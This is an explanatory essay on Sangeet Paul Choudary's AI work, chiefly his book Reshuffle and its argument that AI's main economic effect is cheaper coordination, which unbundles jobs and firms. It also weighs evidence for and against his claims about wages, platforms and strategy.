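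Even so, the judges may well have had *Reshuffle* in mind. Thinkers50 often attached a particular work to a shortlisted name, and Boston University's *Questrom Professor Emeritus Venkat Venkatraman Named To The Thinkers50 Strategy Award Shortlist* (2025) ties another entry for the same award to a book on AI and data. Crowdsourcing Week's page about Choudary's book, also titled *Reshuffle*, mentions his shortlisting at the top. But the judges gave the award to Choudary rather than to the book, and the only reason they published was his platform work.

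## How did Choudary move from platforms to AI, and what does the AI work claim?

Choudary's work on AI grew out of an interest in what platforms do to the people who work through them. In *The architecture of digital labour platforms*, a paper for the International Labour Organization, Choudary (2018) argued that a platform's design strongly influences whether it empowers its workers or exploits them. He examined how far power is centralised, how platforms retain customers and workers, and how they monitor and reward work, and he recommended policies to improve working conditions. *Platform Scale* had treated many of these features as tools for founders. For example, a rating system reassures passengers, but it also lets a company discipline drivers without hiring a manager.

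Choudary's main outlet is now a newsletter called Platforms, AI, and the Economics of BigTech. Its archive page, *Generative AI*, lists a dozen posts between April 2025 and January 2026 on AI that produces text, images or code. In the April post, Choudary called faith in the "human touch" a fallacy. Choudary argued in May that readers should stop judging AI by the tasks it fails at and look instead at the systems it breaks. Choudary also continued to write about platforms, covering supply chains and ecosystems in September 2025.

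In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, Choudary explained how his platform books led to his book on AI. The success of the platform books got him invited to boardrooms, where directors asked what their platform strategy should be. He came to think this was the wrong question, because an established company's advantage depends on many choices that fit together, and copying one idea from a startup rarely improves the whole. He said companies were now making the same mistake by asking what their AI strategy should be.

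His example of the mistake is Kodak. By his account, it led the American market in both digital cameras and digital printing a few years before its bankruptcy, so it had not been slow to adopt the technology. But Kodak used it to improve its old business, when people cared less about owning and printing photographs and wanted to share them.

### The argument of *Reshuffle*

Choudary self-published *Reshuffle: Who Wins When AI Restacks the Knowledge Economy* on 26 July 2025. The bookseller Allstora lists it at 462 pages. He could probably have found a commercial publisher, since BCG Henderson Institute's *Reshuffle with Sangeet Paul Choudary* credits him with more than half a million book sales, but gives no source for the figure.

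The argument rests on three costs, which he set out in CXOTalk's *Why AI Works, But Your Strategy Doesn't*, an interview from 2025:

- **Production** is the cost of making something. When it falls, firms make more.
- **Transaction** is the cost of dealing with customers, suppliers and regulators. When it falls, firms trade more widely.
- **Coordination** is the cost of getting separate people, firms, tools and data to work together. When it falls, people organise the work differently.

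Choudary thinks AI will matter more for the third cost than for the first, which most executives use it to cut by automating tasks. Jobs, firms and industries are bundles of activities, and many exist in their present form because the activities were hard to coordinate separately. If AI makes that easier, the bundles are split up and someone recombines the activities, a process he calls unbundling and rebundling. He expects most of the gains to go to whoever controls the new arrangement.

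The book's main historical example is the shipping container. At first it let cranes do the work of dockers. It had a larger effect once shipping lines, railways and truckers agreed on a standard box, which could travel from factory to customer without anyone unpacking it. Freight became cheap and reliable, so manufacturers no longer needed their suppliers nearby. Companies such as Intel could compete on a single component, whereas IBM had once made whole computers. Singapore invested early in this system and grew rich, while Liverpool lost both its port trade and its factories.

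Shrinath V (2025), in *The Real Shifts Happening with AI*, names four tensions in the book, each a contest over who gains power:

| Tension | A possible example |
|---|---|
| Workers and their tools | Satellite navigation makes a taxi driver's knowledge of the streets less valuable. |
| Tool providers and the firms that use them | AI companies let clients do work they once bought from consultants. |
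| Consolidating businesses and disrupted industries | Microsoft and Salesforce sell AI customer support in competition with call centres. |
| Empowered individuals and entrenched incumbents | One entrepreneur built the software company Base44 in six months and sold it for $80 million. |

The first three examples come from Choudary's book or interviews, and the last from the strategy writer Rita McGrath. The tensions overlap, because a company that sells AI to consultants may also be taking over their industry.

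### Coordination without consensus

Choudary (2026) published a shorter version of the idea in Harvard Business Review that February. In *AI's Big Payoff Is Coordination, Not Automation*, he argued that AI can greatly reduce the "translation" costs that keep teams, tools and data from working together. He worked through a construction case the same year in The OSVerse's *How AI Will Reshape the Knowledge Economy*, an interview with the investor Jim O'Shaughnessy.

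Architects, engineers and builders use design software from companies such as Autodesk and Bentley, whose programs store work in different formats. Suppose ten firms on a project use ten formats. Linking every pair directly would take 45 converters. With one shared format they would need only ten, but someone would have to get all ten firms to accept it.

According to Choudary, there have been two ways to do that. The firms can agree on a format, as the transport companies did over the container, or one company can become powerful enough to impose its own, as Amazon does with sellers. AI offers a third way, which he calls "coordination without consensus". A model reads all ten formats and gives everyone a single view of the project, while each firm keeps its own software.

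He said new AI companies in construction are doing this, and that none of them is trying to beat Autodesk at design. He does not expect them to stay neutral, because once enough customers make decisions from the shared view, the company that provides it can dictate terms to the software makers. His Brookings essay describes the same control point, which is why his AI work reads as a continuation of his platform work.

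The mechanism is plausible, but a model can get the height of a beam wrong without anyone noticing, whereas it is obvious when a container doesn't fit on a truck. Someone has to check the model's output, and on a building site that could use up much of the saving. Autodesk can also restrict access to its files or build the same layer itself. The container shows that cheaper coordination can remake an industry, but not that AI can provide it, because the container succeeded through the sort of agreement that AI is supposed to make unnecessary.

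### Above or below the algorithm

Choudary's account of jobs begins with the typist. He told CXOTalk that word processors made typists faster but did not automate typing. Firms had paid for skilled typists because mistakes on paper were expensive to correct. Once corrections cost nothing, anyone could type well enough, and the typist's job disappeared even though people still typed.

Choudary concludes that workers should ask which problem their employer pays them to solve, and whether AI removes it. Machines do much of an anaesthetist's job, but the anaesthetist earns a high salary for taking responsibility if something goes wrong. (Anaesthetists still insert breathing tubes themselves, so Choudary overstated the point when he said machines do every task.) Similarly, an auditor whose signature the law requires is in a better position than a copywriter, even if AI can draft the work of both.

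Choudary distinguishes between jobs above and below the algorithm. Uber's data scientists work above it, because they design the system that sets fares and assigns rides, and they earn well from its success. Uber's drivers work below it, because the system determines where they go and what they earn. With navigation software, they no longer need to know the city.

Choudary expects AI to push many office jobs below the algorithm in the same way. A reader who works in online advertising told him this had already happened there, because skilled staff had spent years training the software that places adverts, and it had absorbed the judgement that made them valuable. Choudary also pointed to studies in which AI helps less skilled workers most. He went too far in saying that they then produce better work than skilled colleagues, because a narrower gap only means they are catching up. A narrower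 gap would still be enough for his argument, since an employer has less reason to pay extra for experience when a beginner with AI comes close.

The distinction is useful but rough. Many people are on both sides of it, such as a doctor who chooses which AI tools a clinic buys and then works to a schedule set by software. It is also a weak predictor of pay by itself, because a worker managed by an algorithm can still earn well if few others can do the job.

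### A bigger market and lower pay

In *The Jevons Misunderstanding*, a newsletter post from June 2026, Choudary accepts that demand for knowledge work will often grow as AI makes it cheaper, but says this leaves open who benefits. He is responding to optimists about AI and jobs, who often appeal to the Jevons paradox to argue that demand will grow enough for workers to be fine. The paradox is named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because engines had become economical to use in more places.

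An invented example shows how a worker's pay can fall while the market for her work grows. A translator handles ten documents a week at $100 each and earns $1,000. With AI she can handle 80, the price falls to $20, and customers now spend $1,600 a week. If they hire her directly, she earns 60% more. If they instead use a platform that drafts each translation by machine and pays her $8 to check it, she earns $640, which is 36% less than before, for handling eight times as many documents.

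Choudary gives three reasons to expect the second outcome. AI can separate workers from their customers, turn their ongoing work into training data, and break their expertise into pieces that the software absorbs. In the example, the platform can pay $8 only if plenty of other people could do the checking. If demand grew so fast that checkers ran short, it would have to pay more. So the outcome depends on how scarce people who can do the remaining work are, which will vary by occupation.

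The post includes data on six jobs in which demand and wages have diverged. These cases show that this can happen, but not how often, and wages can lag behind demand for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a rush of newcomers into a trade. To his credit, Choudary built a page for the argument that lists what would count against it. He says the page's data refresh every month and that an AI agent flags any that contradict its claims.

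### China, regulation and tax

In January 2026 Choudary published a post called "US vs China: How to win the wrong AI race", which contrasts the two countries' AI companies. American companies treat the model as the product and expect to profit from it. In his view, Chinese companies want models to be cheap so that they can profit from the energy, factories and robots used with them, and from the systems that connect these. A carmaker benefits from cheap petrol for much the same reason. Choudary made the same contrast at greater length to The OSVerse.

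He added that this did not settle which country was right. As in his Brookings essay, he treats a country's companies as if they followed one plan, which weakens his argument. His own examples of companies that improve their product, batteries and charging network together include Tesla, which is American.

Choudary suspects that American AI companies call for regulation partly because they fear this Chinese approach. His own proposals are brief. He told CXOTalk that AI will shift income from labour to capital, so governments will need new ways to tax and redistribute it, but he did not suggest a particular tax. He also wants "learning regulation", in which many bodies watch what happens and adjust, because he thinks a single authority would be too slow. His published work on AI concerns economic power rather than safety or extinction.

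### The companion and newer work

Choudary had promised a companion to *Reshuffle* for early 2026 and first planned it as another book. On 31 May, he announced in *How to reimagine your work in the age of AI* (Choudary, 2026) that it was a website instead. Readers can explore a map of the book's concepts, follow separate paths on jobs, organisations, ecosystems and the economy, or scroll through the main story. He has applied unbundling to his own work. He thinks a book is still the best way to make a persuasive case, but that readers are better off getting practical advice from AI while they work.

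He has also fed sixteen years of notes into a database that links his ideas and shows gaps between them. He told The OSVerse that he was using it to check a new edition of *Reshuffle*, due later in 2026. In the same interview, he mentioned another new article in Harvard Business Review, which argues that AI will let people learn as they work, because it can watch how they do a job and give feedback.

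That summer he compared AI to streaming in *Scarcity and strategy*. Television networks had only a few prime-time slots, so they chose safe programmes with famous actors. Streaming removed that limit, which made odder programmes for smaller audiences worth making. Companies have likewise had to ration analysis because experts' time was expensive, but AI now lets them explore thousands of options.

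Choudary doubts the common conclusion that human judgement will become more valuable because someone has to choose among the options. AI can rank and criticise options too, and where tests are cheap, a company can try many and keep what works. Choosing the right question may matter more than choosing among options. He argues that the advantage lies in a "learning architecture", a system that frames a problem, generates options, tests them and uses the results in the next round. He concedes that a company can't rely on repeated testing for an acquisition or a reorganisation, because these are hard to reverse.

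His next book will be called *Unfair Advantage*. According to McGrath's *A Sneak Peek Inside Sangeet Paul Choudary's Next Book*, it argues that the leading strategy frameworks from the 1970s to the early 2000s assumed stable industries, while AI makes industry boundaries uncertain. The frameworks it criticizes include Porter's five forces, which the 2016 article on platforms also criticized. The central example in McGrath's account is Apple, which let record companies keep most of the price of a song and made its money on the iPod, then turned the iPod into an app on the iPhone.

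### Does the coordination thesis hold up?

Choudary picked the cases in *Reshuffle* as illustrations, and many of them don't involve generative AI. The shipping container, Kodak and Uber all came before it, as did the rise of Shein, the Chinese fashion company, which he uses as a model of learning across a supply chain. Shein spots trends online, has partner factories make 50 to 100 of each design, and orders more of whatever sells. Choudary told CXOTalk that Shein had applied TikTok's lessons to manufacturing, but Shein was selling clothes years before TikTok existed, so the two are better seen as parallels. These cases make it believable that coordination matters, but they can't show how much AI lowers its cost.

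Even direct measurements could be hard to interpret. Suppose AI doubled the amount of code a company's programmers wrote, but the company released only a little more software. Something other than coding would be limiting output, as Choudary would predict. But the cause could just as easily be testing, security checks or a shortage of ideas worth building as poor coordination between teams. Even if it were poor coordination, the figures wouldn't show that AI can improve it. A fairer test would compare similar companies, some using AI only to write code and others also using it to connect their teams.

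Choudary doesn't claim to have such evidence. When a CXOTalk viewer asked for studies comparing the gains from faster tasks with the gains from entirely new ways of working, he said the second kind is very hard to measure because the new system does not exist yet. He thought studies could offer trends and signals, but no exact numbers. That is reasonable for a forecast, but it fits poorly with his confidence that executives who focus on tasks are wrong.

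A bigger difficulty is that the thesis of unbundling and rebundling fits opposite outcomes. He and the BCG Henderson Institute discussed a move towards a more modular, on-demand economy, in which firms assemble what they need from outside. But he told The OSVerse to expect "a new form of reintegration", in which a company owns the whole production system to guarantee results. To make the thesis useful as a prediction, he would need to say which industries will break up, which will consolidate, and roughly when.

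Published criticism has been mild. Towson, in *4 GenAI Lessons from Choudary's Book Reshuffle*, recommends the book but calls it a series of frameworks rather than a single strategy. A review on the blog Manuscrypts praises its reasoning and examples, but complains of repetition, chapters that read like blog posts and the lack of an index. Choudary does not seem to have answered either reviewer directly. He told O'Shaughnessy that he had spent the year since publication checking the book's concepts against events, and that the new edition would be more nuanced about where they apply.
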